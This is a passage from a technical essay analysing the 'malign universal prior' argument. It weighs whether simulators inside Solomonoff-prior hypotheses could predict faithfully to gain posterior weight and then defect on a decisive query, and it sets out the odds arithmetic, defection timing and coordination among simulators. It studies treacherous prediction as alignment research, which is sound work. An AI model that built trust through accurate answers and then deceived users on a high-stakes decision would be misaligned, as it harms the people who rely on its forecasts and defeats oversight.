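Cohen's best estimate was that the honest model is shorter than the treacherous one. A treacherous model has to compute the truth and also determine when and how to deviate from it, so the part that computes the truth should be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the program that contains it, because a few lines of code can generate a very long program and then run it. If the shortest description of a person works this way, the simulation of that person is a subroutine of a smaller program. Cohen would then have to show that any reasoning that simulators use to compress the data could also be written into a program without simulators. Christiano saw this as the real difficulty.

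Cohen also tried a regress argument. If for any true hypothesis there is a treacherous one that ends up with more weight, then treating the treacherous one as the truth should yield a second treacherous hypothesis that outweighs it, then a third, and so on without end. Christiano replied that the first treacherous hypothesis gains more weight because it replaces a poor simplicity prior with a better one and so finds the truth faster, and that there is no reason to expect a second such improvement. He allowed that different treacherous hypotheses might have the most weight at different lengths of data, one after a billion symbols and another after a trillion, with each dropping out once it defects.

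Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, at first expected a small ratio. She reasoned that if placing our laws of physics inside a malign simulation hypothesis compresses them only a little, the simulators gain little. If it compresses them a great deal, perhaps by predicting the values of physical constants, then the hypothesis explains something that ordinary physics does not. In that case, she argued, we should conclude that we are probably living in such a simulation, which would be a bigger problem than a treacherous predictor. Christiano doubted this last inference. He said the shortest algorithm that predicts well might work by reasoning about which parts of reality matter, but that would not persuade him that reality itself works that way. Kosoy's inference holds only if the prior that someone writes into a predictor very closely matches that person's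 real beliefs.

Kosoy later marked her argument with the words "I was wrong". Her correction concerned the bridge rules, her term for the part of a hypothesis that specifies where in its universe the predictor's observations come from. An ordinary hypothesis must specify one sensor out of everything in its universe, which takes many bits. In a malign simulation hypothesis the choice of sensor is less arbitrary, because simulators look for places where a predictor is worth attacking. Kosoy conceded that this could compress the bridge rules "by a lot", even if the laws of physics compress no further.

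To remove the advantage, Kosoy proposed a different prior. It draws a hypothesis with Solomonoff's weights, then passes the hypothesis's output through a randomly drawn finite-state machine, a simple device that reads symbols one at a time. The hypothesis supplies the physics, and the machine supplies the bridge rules. Because large machines are common under this prior, every hypothesis gets elaborate bridge rules with little penalty to its probability, and simulators gain no advantage by explaining them. Another participant worried that a giant universe could run every possible program and leave the machine to pick out the right one. Kosoy answered that selecting a program this way would be far less probable than drawing it directly.

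Her new prior differs from the old one only by a constant factor, but she noted that the problem it was meant to fix is also "merely" a constant factor. The bounds based on K(μ|x) have the same problem, because their unspecified constant could absorb a 100-bit advantage for simulators.

Christiano found this approach frightening, since an attacker needs only one gap between the prior people write down and the right one. Kosoy thought most gaps would be useless to an attacker. If the prior favors a certain kind of universe, it also favors simulators who evolved in such universes. Those simulators will tend to share the bias and aim at universes of the same kind, so the bias would raise or lower both sides of the ratio together.

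### Sampling important worlds directly

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute the advantage that Kosoy conceded to simulators. They take Christiano's simulators to be beings who pick at random from worlds that are important and exploitable, reproduce the data of the world they picked, and later insert a false prediction. Whatever distribution over worlds the simulators use, another hypothesis samples from it directly, without simulators. This hypothesis saves as many bits on the sensor's location as the simulators do, and it never inserts a false prediction. Its share therefore counts toward r, on the truth's side of the ratio.

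Cohen and Hutter compare what the direct hypothesis and the one with simulators need to specify. Both must specify which important world is ours and where in that world the data come from. The direct hypothesis must also define an important and exploitable world, while the other must describe a universe whose inhabitants take up this particular scheme. They think the second description is longer. They argue that intelligent beings would not necessarily take on such a project. The inhabitants would have to be "immune to concerns of futility, unverifiability, and expense" and would be pursuing a very abstract payoff. They also argue, much as Kosoy had, that if the hypothesis with simulators were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own world.

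Cohen and Hutter's argument undercuts one motivation for Christiano's original case, which began from the observation that specifying where the data come from takes so many bits that there must be room for improvement. They call this a mistake because the simulators also have to pick the right location among all those they might choose, and the odds against them match the penalty to an ordinary hypothesis for specifying it. That seems right if the simulators choose blindly. But it does not by itself answer Kosoy's point, since choosing only important locations improves the odds, so the argument has to depend on the direct sampler.

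Christiano had already answered an earlier form of the objection by saying that simulators can concentrate on important decisions without having to specify what "important" means. A hypothesis that samples important worlds directly must contain a definition of importance, or a short recipe that leads to one, whereas a hypothesis with simulators needs only a universe and an output channel. The inhabitants of that universe can work out which predictions matter without making the program longer, and they can write to whichever channel is easiest to specify.

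The dispute then depends on two lengths: that of the shortest way to pick out an important prediction, and that of the shortest way to pick out a channel that simulators would control. The second length also depends on the simulators' motives. If only one in a thousand civilizations able to control such a channel would bother, it grows by about 10 bits, which matters a good deal if the two lengths are close and hardly at all if they differ by 100 bits. Christiano thought it very likely that the channel is easier to specify, and that simulators would then control every important prediction. He agreed that if the prediction is easier to specify directly, they might capture a few predictions, but too small a fraction to worry about. Neither side derived its estimate from a particular universal machine. Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the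 advanced AI systems that people will end up building.

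## Why simulators would predict faithfully

The malign-to-true ratio stays at its prior value only while the simulators give the same probabilities as the true hypothesis. Premise 2 assumes that they do this until the decisive query. The argument for this assumption starts from what the simulators would lose by predicting differently.

### What a false prediction costs

Take the odds of a simulator hypothesis against the true one, meaning its probability divided by the probability of μ. When a symbol arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by g/p, where g is the probability the simulators gave to that symbol and p is the probability μ gave. Taking logarithms, every bit of log loss beyond μ's own halves the odds:

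log2(odds after) = log2(odds before) − excess log loss in bits.

Suppose that μ is deterministic and that the simulators give each correct symbol a probability of 0.99, leaving 0.01 for false ones. Each step then lowers their log-odds by log2(1/0.99) = 0.0145 bits. Over 1,000 steps this comes to 14.5 bits, which divides their odds by about 23,000. Over 10,000 steps it comes to 145 bits, which divides their odds by a 44-digit number. The last column of the table shows how long initial odds of 2^100 to one in the simulators' favor would last.

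| Probability given to each correct symbol | Bits lost in 1,000 steps | Bits lost in 10,000 steps | Steps until a 100-bit advantage is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 693,000 |
| 0.999 | 1.4 | 14 | 69,000 |
| 0.99 | 14.5 | 145 | 6,900 |
| 0.9 | 152 | 1,520 | 660 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

Constant tampering is also an inefficient way for the simulators to influence the user. While they hold nearly all the posterior, shading every answer by one percent moves the user's forecast from 100 percent to 99, and few users would act differently. A single false answer given with 99.9 percent confidence loses the simulators about 10 bits, so they could give fourteen such answers for the 145 bits they would lose over 10,000 steps of shading.

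Solomonoff induction's bound on total error rules out simulators lying early and often, but it allows occasional lies. One reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argued that agents inside the prior "have zero degrees of freedom to use for influence", because with enough data Solomonoff induction predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. That seems right for steady influence, since lies told at any fixed rate will exhaust any finite advantage. But simulators with a 100-bit advantage who tell one lie that uses up 10 bits still have 90, and they can keep those indefinitely by returning to accurate prediction.

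Accidents also reduce the simulators' share. If μ is deterministic and the inhabitants write out a definite string, one wrong bit eliminates their program. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, because a machine fails or a dissenting faction gains access to the controls. About 37 percent of such civilizations would have made no errors after a million bits, a loss of 1.4 bits for the group. After a billion bits, the loss would be over 1,400 bits. To keep its share over a long run of data, a civilization needs an error rate that shrinks as the data grow.

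A program that reads a cell in the Game of Life from the first tick outputs many bits before life has evolved to control the cell, and those bits would almost certainly fail to match the user's data. Xu answers that the program can start reading later, and that a late start time can have a short description even though it is a large number. (10^100 takes far fewer symbols than a typical number of its size.) The true hypothesis must also specify when its data start, so this requirement doesn't penalize only simulators. Wyeth is less sure. One obstacle he lists, which the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski noticed, is that the simulations may occur so late in their universe's history that pointing to them takes too many bits. The argument would then require life to evolve fairly quickly.

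### Matching a random truth

When μ is random, simulators do best on average by announcing μ's own probabilities, not by being right as often as possible. If the true chance of rain is 90 percent every day and they announce 99 percent, they gain a little on each rainy day and lose a lot on each dry one. On average they lose 0.21 bits a day, or 21 bits in 100 days. Announcing 100 percent would eliminate them on the first dry day. For a fair coin, a forecast of 60 percent heads loses an average of 0.029 bits a toss, or 29 bits in a thousand tosses. These averages are the relative entropy from the proof of the theorem, which is zero only when the forecast matches μ.

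Over long sequences the tolerance becomes very small. Simulators who can lose at most 10 bits over a billion coin tosses must keep their probability for heads within about 0.006 percentage points of one half.

The inhabitants of a universe write down one definite bit at a time, but they can express a probability by spreading their output over many samples. The universal machine may keep reading random bits while a program runs, so a program can simulate a universe with chance events, and its inhabitants can let those events decide what they write. Cohen and Hutter describe the beings in Christiano's argument as randomizing in this way, so that some of them "luck into" the data that the predictor has seen.

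Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 equally likely strings, and one run in 1,024 writes the string that came up, so the simulators' surviving weight falls by 10 bits. The fair-coin hypothesis gave that string a probability of 1/1,024, so its weight also falls by 10 bits, and the ratio between the two weights stays the same. If the inhabitants favored some strings over others, the ratio would fall on average by exactly the losses computed above.

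Matching chance events is harder for simulators whose own universe has none. Their samples can then vary only with the places where they write, and a trillion separate samples cover only about 40 coin tosses. After that, one sample or none is left, and each further toss has an even chance of eliminating it. Wyeth quotes a version of the argument by the programmer Wei Dai, in which a civilization runs a trillion simulations of the user's world. Dai assumes for simplicity that both worlds are deterministic, so the difficulty doesn't arise there, but it would for any user whose sensor picks up true noise.

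Simulators also have to decide whose data to imitate, because samples used for one world are unavailable for others. Xu points out that no predictor can beat Solomonoff induction across all possible worlds, so the simulators must do worse than it somewhere. They would accept poor predictions for worlds they don't want to influence, so accuracy for one user need not mean accuracy for everyone. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that gives the simulators' own universe a large weight. Ignoring the rest concentrates the simulators' weight by 20 to 30 bits. Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, and focusing on those is worth another 10 bits. These numbers are guesses, and according to the direct-sampling objection, a program without simulators might make the same savings.

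### Does the lie make the program longer?

An objection that Xu calls "Malign implies complex" would, if correct, defeat the argument at an earlier step. According to this objection, as in Cohen's case for the honest model, a program that predicts correctly and then turns malign must be longer than one that only predicts, and so has less weight.

For a switch that somebody writes into the program, the objection is correct, and the size of the effect can be worked out. Take the shortest program for μ and add an instruction: follow μ until step T, then give a certain false answer. The instruction needs some fixed number of bits, c, for the switch and the false answer, and about K(T) bits for the step. The weight of the result is

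2^(−K(μ) − c − K(T)) = w(μ) · 2^(−c) · 2^(−K(T)).

Although there are infinitely many choices of T, the total weight of the timed liars is bounded. The machine must detect where the description of T ends, so no valid description can be the beginning of another. For any such set of descriptions, the sum of 2^(−length) is at most one, so all the timed liars together weigh at most 2^(−c) · w(μ). If c were zero, they could at most match the weight of μ. If c is 10 bits, they have at most a thousandth of its weight, and by the rule for small shares they can shift no forecast by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

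A standard way of writing T so that the machine knows where it ends uses 28 bits for any T between roughly half a million and a million. A few of these numbers, such as 1,000,000, have much shorter descriptions, but most do not. The same sum covers other triggers, so replacing the step number with a condition such as "when the user asks about a vaccine" gives the liars no advantage. The last row of the 0101 table was a liar of this sort, three bits longer than the alternating hypothesis it copied.

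The hypotheses that predict faithfully until a set step and then deviate also lose total weight over time. Each is eliminated once it makes a false prediction, and the prior adds no new weight to replace it. Suppose, for example, that switching step T has weight 1/(T(T+1)), so that the weights sum to one. The hypotheses that have not switched after t steps then have a total weight of 1/(t+1), which is a loss of about 10 bits after a thousand steps, 20 after a million and 30 after a billion. With weights 2^(−K(T)), the decline is slower than any computable rate, because extremely large switching steps with short descriptions keep relatively high weights.

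Wyeth applies this reasoning to simulators who intervene at pivotal moments, which he assumes have short descriptions. Short descriptions are limited in number, so such moments become rare, and a predictor that keeps seeing no intervention should eventually learn that it is not in that kind of simulation. Wei Dai had suggested that the simulators could avoid this by halting each simulation after its intervention and starting another from an untouched copy, so that their combined weight never fell. But the prior fixes the total weight of all the simulations a universe will ever run, and a later simulation can only hold weight that an earlier one did not get. Their combined share must eventually fall, though perhaps very slowly. Wyeth concedes that fear of such simulators could influence a predictor for many years.

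Xu answers the objection by arguing that simulators don't work like timed liars. Their program contains no instruction to lie. The inhabitants work out the strategy of predicting well first and exploiting their record later, and they carry it out themselves, so the switch to lying adds no length to the program.

A program can match a simple hypothesis for a long time and then depart from it, even if it simulates no inhabitants. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A program that checks each n from 2 upward, printing 0 if this holds and 1 if it fails, prints 0 more than 900 million times before its first 1, because the smallest counterexample is 906,150,257. Until then its output matches the hypothesis "always 0". The program's text doesn't contain that number or any instruction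 to switch.

Pólya's program is longer than "always 0", so it has less weight throughout. Any program that departs from μ at step T can be used to describe T, as the first step at which the two disagree. A program can therefore depart late without extra length only if it was short for some other reason. Xu's reply removes the extra length for the switch, but the comparison is still between the whole program for μ and the whole program for the universe and its channel. If μ is as simple as "always 0", simulators have no chance. They can compete only where the shortest program for μ is long.

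### Does the strategy come free with intelligence?

The switch adds nothing only if the inhabitants' plan follows from the rest of the program. Cohen and Hutter deny that it does, writing that the behavior "does not follow inexorably from the beings being intelligent". The inhabitants must care about the universal prior and be willing to keep their output accurate for a very long time. They must also do this without ever learning whether their predictions matched anyone's data or whether the lie worked, since what a program prints has no effect on the universe it is running.

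If only one universe in a million with intelligent life produces such a civilization, that rarity counts against simulators by about 20 bits. Xu stresses that the argument requires only one suitable universe to exist. This is consistent with the penalty, because there are about a million times as many programs with 20 extra bits, so one of them probably contains a civilization of the right kind. Unlike the penalty for shading answers, this one doesn't grow with the data.

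Whether 20 bits is a lot depends on the comparison. Xu estimates the length of a whole program with simulators in it. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the shortest, because he expects simulators to concentrate on predictors whose language suits them. Adding about 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for the output channel, gives a total of perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits, within a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes are a guess, since nobody has found such a pattern. Xu also estimates that the observations of someone about to make an important decision with the Solomonoff prior contain at least a million bytes of information, and concludes that this leaves plenty of room to specify a universe whose inhabitants want to interfere.

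The 20 bits of motive are negligible next to a million bytes, but they should be compared with the difference in length between the simulator hypothesis and the true one. The true hypothesis also has to single out the same user, with the same data, facing the same decision, so most of the million bytes cancel. Cohen and Hutter's remark therefore weakens premise 2 without refuting it, and how much it does so depends on the disputed ratio.

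Some inhabitants might predict faithfully without planning to defect. Xu speculates that some agents might value good predictions for their own sake, and might therefore dominate the prior for unimportant tasks that nobody wants to exploit. As long as they stay accurate, their forecasts match the truth's, so they belong on its side of the ratio. Xu worries that they might still want to make our world more predictable.

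### Is it worth the computation?

The prior doesn't penalize running time, but running time matters to the inhabitants of a universe. To match a user's data, they have to compute that data, which may mean simulating the user's world in great detail on computers they could use for something else they value. Xu raises the objection that this may take so much computation that simulators decide not to do it.

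Xu answers that much of the work need only be done once. A civilization that has worked out how other universes use the prior can apply that knowledge to many of them, so influencing one more may take few extra resources. Some universes will also have far more computing power than others, and their inhabitants might easily simulate simpler worlds. Even if the program samples a cell at every tick, the inhabitants can finish their calculations first and broadcast the results later at full speed, provided their physics allows a machine that fast. If it doesn't, they would look for the simplest channel they can control.

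Xu says the weak point is precision. Simulators can take shortcuts if they need only the broad outlines of the user's world, but not if the data depend on exact details of its history. Xu sketches a defense in which the user lets very precise historical data determine which universal machine defines the prior. Simulators would have to reproduce that history before they knew whether the chosen machine gave them any weight. The defense fails if some universes can reproduce histories with little computation, or if simulators in different universes coordinate. Also, if everyone who thinks about the Solomonoff prior concludes that it is malign and refuses to use it, no one gains by devoting computation to influencing it.

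In the 2024 post, nostalgebraist doubted that the computation was possible even in principle. Suppose simulators search for a user whose predictor runs many programs, including the simulators' own. A full simulation of that user contains a simulation of the simulators, which contains another user, and so on. Each level also includes galaxies and other matter irrelevant to the prediction, so it runs more slowly than the level above it. By the time the simulators see the user reading their channel, they have already passed the moment when they could have written on it.

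Readers of the post replied that people often influence a process without simulating it. One gave the example of ten experts advising a government, where one expert can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and exploit the other experts' weaknesses, without simulating the government. nostalgebraist had allowed that simulators might infer the user's behavior instead of simulating it, but thought it would be much harder for them to work out which false answer they would want at a point in the future they had not yet simulated.

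The loop also matters less for faithful prediction than for what comes after it. To match the user's record, simulators need only the sensor data. If those data come from weather or telescopes and do not depend on the predictor's forecasts, there is no loop. The loop appears once the forecasts begin to affect the user's actions, and through them the data.

nostalgebraist's second doubt concerned the kind of predictor that anyone would build. Real users would have to rely on a computable approximation, and a good one would favor programs that finish quickly. A program that runs an entire universe in order to print a few bits is just what such a predictor would neglect. On this view, simulators can influence the Solomonoff prior, which nobody uses, and cannot influence the predictors that people do use. One reader accepted part of this. Simulators inside a predictor must be running a more efficient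 method than the predictor itself, so a predictor that already made the best possible use of its computing time would leave them no opening. The same reader added that the algorithms people build usually fall short of that.

The speed prior, as Xu describes it, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that takes a thousand times as long as the honest one therefore gets a penalty of only about 10 extra bits. It would have to be about 10^30 times slower to cancel a 100-bit advantage. Evolving a civilization that masters physics and then simulates other worlds might well take that long, so Xu thinks faster programs could dominate. But the honest program may be slow too. A commenter under Wyeth's post observed that a limit on running time will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it is so inefficient, and that the predictor may then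 settle on a faster program that is itself a predictor. Xu also reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that the quickest method for a fast program may still be to search for another program and run it, and that other program might not be benign.

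## How simulators would pick the query on which to defect

Simulators keep their share of the posterior by predicting faithfully, but they gain nothing from it until they use it. Most predictions in a long sequence give them little to gain by lying. When simulators dominate the posterior, a false rain forecast makes the user carry an umbrella on a dry day, but people may act for years on a false answer about which vaccine to produce. A lie told with the same confidence adds the same number of bits to the total error in both cases. Simulators who can make only one large error would therefore save it for the query with the greatest consequences.

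In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu gives the example of a query asking which program people should write and run next. Simulators could answer it with a program that recreates them in the user's world. Xu also mentions Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity might, as a last resort, use the Solomonoff prior to construct the goals that will control the entire future. Premise 3 assumes that simulators can tell queries like these from ordinary ones.

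### What simulators would have to know

The programs that Solomonoff induction averages over receive no input from the user. Each one prints a string, and the predictor favors those that match the data. Simulators inside such a program therefore can't watch queries arrive and wait for an important one. They have to work out, from inside their own universe, what data a user elsewhere will have seen and which later symbol that user's important decision depends on. By contrast, the hypotheses of the imitation learner in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* receive the record of past interactions, so a treacherous one could search that record for signs that it is time to defect.

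In replying to Cohen's criticism of his 2016 post, Christiano described how simulators might manage without such a record. He told a story from the simulators' point of view, warning that it was not particularly realistic. A very old civilization discovers that its physics is a tiny Turing machine, perhaps with 22 states. It has already simulated astronomical numbers of other civilizations, and knows that perhaps one in a million of them uses something like Turing machines as its model of computation. It concludes that it may exist only in the reasoning of someone using the Solomonoff prior. It then devotes a tiny fraction of its energies to exploiting this, which still amounts to a billion billion years of effort.

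The civilization runs historical simulations to learn who uses such predictors, what decisions they face, how they define the prior and how they connect the predictor to its sensors. It samples the data these users would feed in, favoring users whose prior gives the civilization's universe a large weight and whose decisions it most wants to corrupt. It then writes the sampled sequences into whatever channels it can control, for instance by conducting extreme high-energy experiments or building giant structures, but it never learns whether this worked.

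In this story, the civilization picks the decision first and then produces the data that lead up to it, so nobody has to recognize a decisive query when it comes. Premise 3 then becomes a claim about how well simulators could reconstruct a user's history and judge which decisions will matter. No theorem bears on that claim, and the story is a guess about agents nobody has observed.

Simulators would also have to know how the user acts on forecasts, since that determines how large a share they need.

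Cohen doubted that the inhabitants could know how their actions affect the output. For every machine that writes a 1 in certain circumstances, an equally probable machine writes a 0, and the inhabitants have no way to tell which one is running. He thought that a civilization could do little more than make its own world resemble what it wanted observers to believe. He said that in its place he would try to show that virtue pays and that nuclear waste is easy to store, in case anyone was watching.

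Christiano answers the point about 1s and 0s with a calculation that seems right. Suppose the user's data are 0101, the next bit will be 0, and the simulators want the predictor to expect a 1. They try to write 01011. If the machine swaps their 1s and 0s, it prints 10100, which fails on the first bit of the data. It can't print 0101 followed by the true 0. The simulators lose half their weight, or one bit, because they don't know the code, and the true hypothesis loses a similar bit because it must also specify how the sensor's states become 0s and 1s.

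The rest of their disagreement is over estimates. Cohen estimated that guessing a controllable channel correctly would take 40 bits, and later lowered this to 25. He added 15 bits for deciding to imitate data from important worlds and 5 for deciding to defect. Those 5 bits mean that 31 of every 32 civilizations that try to influence their output are only trying to survive, because they believe that a wrong bit would end their simulation. Christiano found the combined 20 bits for motive, or about one civilization in a million, surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible".

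Cohen's 5 bits would matter more than their size suggests, because civilizations that never defect add weight to the true answer. If 31 in 32 civilizations stay faithful, and faithful and defecting civilizations imitate the user's data equally well, the defectors can hold at most about 3 percent of the posterior. That is too little to mislead a user who picks the likelier answer, unless the rest of the posterior is split almost evenly between the answers.

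### Defecting too early or too late

Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important. Suppose, then, that a user asks 1,000 questions, one of which is decisive, and the simulators can't tell which. If they stake their whole share on a query picked at random, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the decisive one. Otherwise, the user gets a false answer to a minor question, the correction arrives, and the simulators lose their share for nothing.

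The larger the simulators' advantage, the more often they can lie and the less they need to know about the user. Suppose they start 100 bits ahead of a deterministic truth, and leave some of their weight on the true answer each time they lie. They can then tell ten lies that the predictor gives with 99.9 percent confidence, for a 1 percent chance of hitting the decisive query among the thousand. At 90 percent confidence they can tell thirty lies, for a 3 percent chance, and at slightly more than 50 percent they can tell 99, for a chance of about 10 percent. If they can narrow the thousand queries down to ten, they can lie on all ten with 99.9 percent confidence and be sure of hitting the right one. This calculation leaves out the user's reaction, and people would probably stop relying on a predictor after a few confident failures.

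The simulators lose no share of the posterior by waiting, but they may miss their chance, because the user might replace the predictor or ask the important question sooner than they calculated. If they schedule the lie even one query too late, they gain nothing from having imitated the user's data perfectly until then.

The following table shows how much simulators gain by waiting for an important query when they can lie only once. One query in a thousand is important, and the simulators can tell which ones are. After each query, there is a fixed chance that people stop using the predictor.

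| Chance that use ends after each query | Chance that an important query still comes | Ordinary queries an important one must be worth for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9% | 112 |

A decision that determines the entire future is presumably worth far more than 112 ordinary ones, so simulators who want to influence such a decision would wait in all three cases. Simulators with modest aims, or only a vague idea of which queries matter, would defect earlier and on less important queries.

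### Simulators with different aims

The prior contains many civilizations, which may want different things. Xu considers the objection that their influences would cancel out. If as many simulators push a decision one way as the other, none can expect to achieve much, and simulators who foresee this won't try.

The objection protects the user only if the simulators do give up. Suppose the question is yes or no, the true answer is yes, and simulators hold 99.9 percent of the posterior, split evenly between the two answers. The predictor then gives yes a probability of 50.05 percent. A user who takes the likelier answer would be right, but with a margin of only a tenth of a percentage point, and a slight tilt toward no among the simulators would reverse the result. If the simulators outweighed the rest of the posterior by a factor of 2^100, their split would have to be even to about thirty decimal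 places for yes to stay ahead.

Christiano expects some civilizations to try to manipulate the prior. If none did, people could trust it, and any civilization that started manipulating it would gain a great deal of influence. He agrees that returns fall as more civilizations join in, which limits the manipulation, but he thinks his argument implies that manipulation would settle at a level where manipulators still hold a large majority of the probability.

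Xu's first reply is that one simple universe may hold most of the influence. A civilization whose program is 10 bits shorter than its nearest rival's outweighs that rival by about a thousand to one. But there are more programs at greater lengths, so whether one civilization dominates depends on how many others have programs nearly as short, which nobody knows. Xu adds that civilizations with different values will care about different decisions, so few civilizations with enough weight may compete over any given decision.

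Xu suggests that even if 100 equally influential civilizations want different outcomes for the same decision, each could act with 1 percent probability and so expect a hundredth of the resources at stake. If they choose independently, each should expect slightly less, because there is a 37 percent chance that none acts, a 37 percent chance that exactly one does, and a 26 percent chance that two or more act and conflict.

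The lottery also works only if each civilization makes its draw before it starts to imitate the user's data. A civilization that matched the data but declined to lie would still add its weight to the true answer. If 99 of the 100 did that, the one that lied would control about 1 percent of the forecast. The draw must also settle what the whole civilization does about a given decision. If each civilization instead chose using chance events inside its universe, 1 percent of its weight would go toward influencing every decision, and all 100 would still be competing.

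Christiano's story includes a similar gamble, in which the civilization attempts the manipulation with a probability of 1 percent and so loses about 7 bits of weight. Cohen objected that this makes no sense for an agent with goals. If a pair of shoes is too expensive at $100, buying it with a probability of 1 percent costs only $1 on average, but yields only a hundredth of a pair. Christiano answered that influence doesn't shrink in proportion to weight. Simulators who outweigh the truth by 1,000 to one have 99.9 percent of the posterior, and halving their weight leaves them with 99.8 percent. Acting 1 percent of the time leaves them with 91 percent, but if they start at only ten to one, it leaves them with 9 percent. The gamble preserves most of the simulators' influence only if they already have a large lead, so it can't help show that they have one.

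Civilizations might also bargain. Xu mentions acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate each keep an agreement because they predict the other will. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that simulators would strike such bargains early in their history to avoid wasting resources on competition. He expects them to use their joint influence to promote compromise values, though he calls this a minority view.

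To bargain in this way, simulators must predict one another without contact. A reader of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* compared this to people who each know different facts about a pyramid and must find its volume. Anyone who is good at geometry and knows which facts the others have can tell who will get the exact answer, without modeling anyone's thoughts. The reader called the extension to simulators speculative because it assumes that they all reason nearly perfectly.

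nostalgebraist replied to this reader that simulators have a reason not to make the prior malign at all. They too live inside some program and may want to work out which one. By manipulating the prior, they spend scarce resources on making that harder for beings like themselves. A bargain might therefore be an agreement to leave the prior alone. This reasoning loses force if some civilizations use the prior and others only exploit it.

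### Whether defections would cluster

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen argued that defections would tend to coincide because some moments are much better for a false prediction than others. The imitation learner can ask a human for help, but people won't tolerate endless requests. As a group, the treacherous hypotheses would do best to spread out their false predictions and exhaust the human's patience. But no single hypothesis gains by contributing to this, so each prefers the most important moment it can find. When the human answers, all the hypotheses that predicted falsely at that moment lose their share of the posterior.

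Christiano replied that a competent treacherous hypothesis would err very rarely, probably much less than once in all the training anyone could feasibly carry out. He didn't believe that 99 percent of smart defectors would make such an incompetent mistake. He also argued that crowding would make a good moment worse. If defectors had a 99.99 percent chance of being discovered at a popular moment and a small chance at another, they should have chosen the other. He compared them to firms that can choose among more countries than there are firms, and so have no reason to crowd into the most attractive one until nobody makes a profit. Cohen accepted that crowding might matter to defectors, but answered that they still wouldn't avoid one another merely to make things harder for the human.

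Another participant asked why the simulators couldn't coordinate on spreading out. Cohen answered that they act once and can't affect one another, and that some hypotheses would always take advantage of the others' restraint. He compared this to fruit on public trees, which some people will eat when it is almost ripe if others wait for it to ripen. The participant pointed out that the prior also contains hypotheses that would cooperate. Cohen thought these would carry little weight if cooperation had to be written into the program, because that would make the program longer.

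The outcome depends on what fraction of the remaining defectors would lie at each good moment to defect. Suppose they start with odds of 2^100 to one against the truth, and feedback eliminates those who lied before the next good moment. If half of them lie each time, it takes 100 moments to bring the odds down to even. It takes about 660 if a tenth lie, about 6,900 if a hundredth do, and 69 billion if only one in a billion does. The counts follow from arithmetic, but the fraction is a guess about the strategy of unknown agents. Cohen expects a fairly constant and substantial fraction, while Christiano expects a tiny one.

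Cohen's clustering helps a user who can ask for the right answer before acting. It could hurt a user of plain Solomonoff induction, where the forecast comes first. If most of the defectors choose the most important query and want the same false answer, they defect together, and the predictor is most confident in that answer when the stakes are highest.

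## Why a bounded total permits one decisive error

Premise 4 is about harm that later correction cannot undo, but the bound limits total error regardless of how much harm each error does. To work out how well the bound protects a user, we also have to consider how much is at stake in each prediction.

### Unequal stakes

Suppose the true hypothesis is deterministic and has a posterior share of r. Let c_t be the stake at step t, meaning the loss from acting on a false answer there, and let e_t be the probability that the mixture gives to false answers. A user who draws answers from the mixture then has an expected loss of c_t · e_t at that step. By Hutter's limit for a deterministic truth, the error probabilities from now on add up to at most ln(1/r). Putting the largest stake, c_max, in place of all the others gives

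Σ c_t · e_t ≤ c_max · ln(1/r).

With an allowance of 20 bits, ln(1/r) is 13.9. If every stake is 1, the user's total expected loss is at most 13.9, however many queries follow. If one stake is instead a billion, the limit rises to 13.9 billion, which is far more than the user could lose on that query, so it doesn't rule out losing the whole stake. The defectors might hold all but about a millionth of the posterior and all lie on that query, for an expected loss of 999,999,046. A user who picks the likelier answer would lose the whole billion.

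Abram Demski makes the related point in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that a prior may be nearly optimal for prediction and still be unsafe for planning, because rare errors can be catastrophic if an adversary selects them. Suppose a user makes 20 wrong guesses on a million queries, one with a stake of a billion and the rest with stakes of 1. If the errors fall at random, the chance of getting the billion-stake query wrong is one in 50,000, and the expected loss is about 20,000. If simulators choose where the same 20 errors fall, the loss is about a billion. Demski suggests that a formal treatment could weight accuracy by importance, but he doesn't offer a theorem that does this.

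Simulators have a harder time misleading users into a dangerous action if the users apply the same posterior to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, as in Hutter's umbrella example. Suppose users can carry out a plan or decline it. Declining always has a loss of 1, and carrying out a harmful plan has a loss of a billion. The true hypothesis predicts that the plan is harmful, and the simulators predict that it is safe and has a loss of 0. Under the mixture, the expected loss from carrying out the plan is r times a billion, so users who minimize expected loss will decline unless r is below one in a billion. The table compares them with the two kinds of user from the earlier examples.

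| Odds of the defectors against the truth | Expected loss if the user draws answers from the mixture | Loss if the user picks the likelier answer | Loss if the user minimizes expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 999 million | 1 billion | 1 |
| 2^20 to 1 | almost 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 |
| 2^30 to 1 | almost 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |

Such a user never takes an action whose true expected loss is more than 1/r times the loss from declining. With a 20-bit allowance, 1/r is about a million. If simulators have the 2^100 advantage that Christiano considered plausible, it is about 10^30, which is no protection. The rule also requires an option with a small loss that doesn't depend on the forecast. If doing nothing could be disastrous, simulators with most of the posterior could predict a disaster unless the user goes ahead, and the rule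 would then favor the plan.

### When small stakes and prompt feedback are enough

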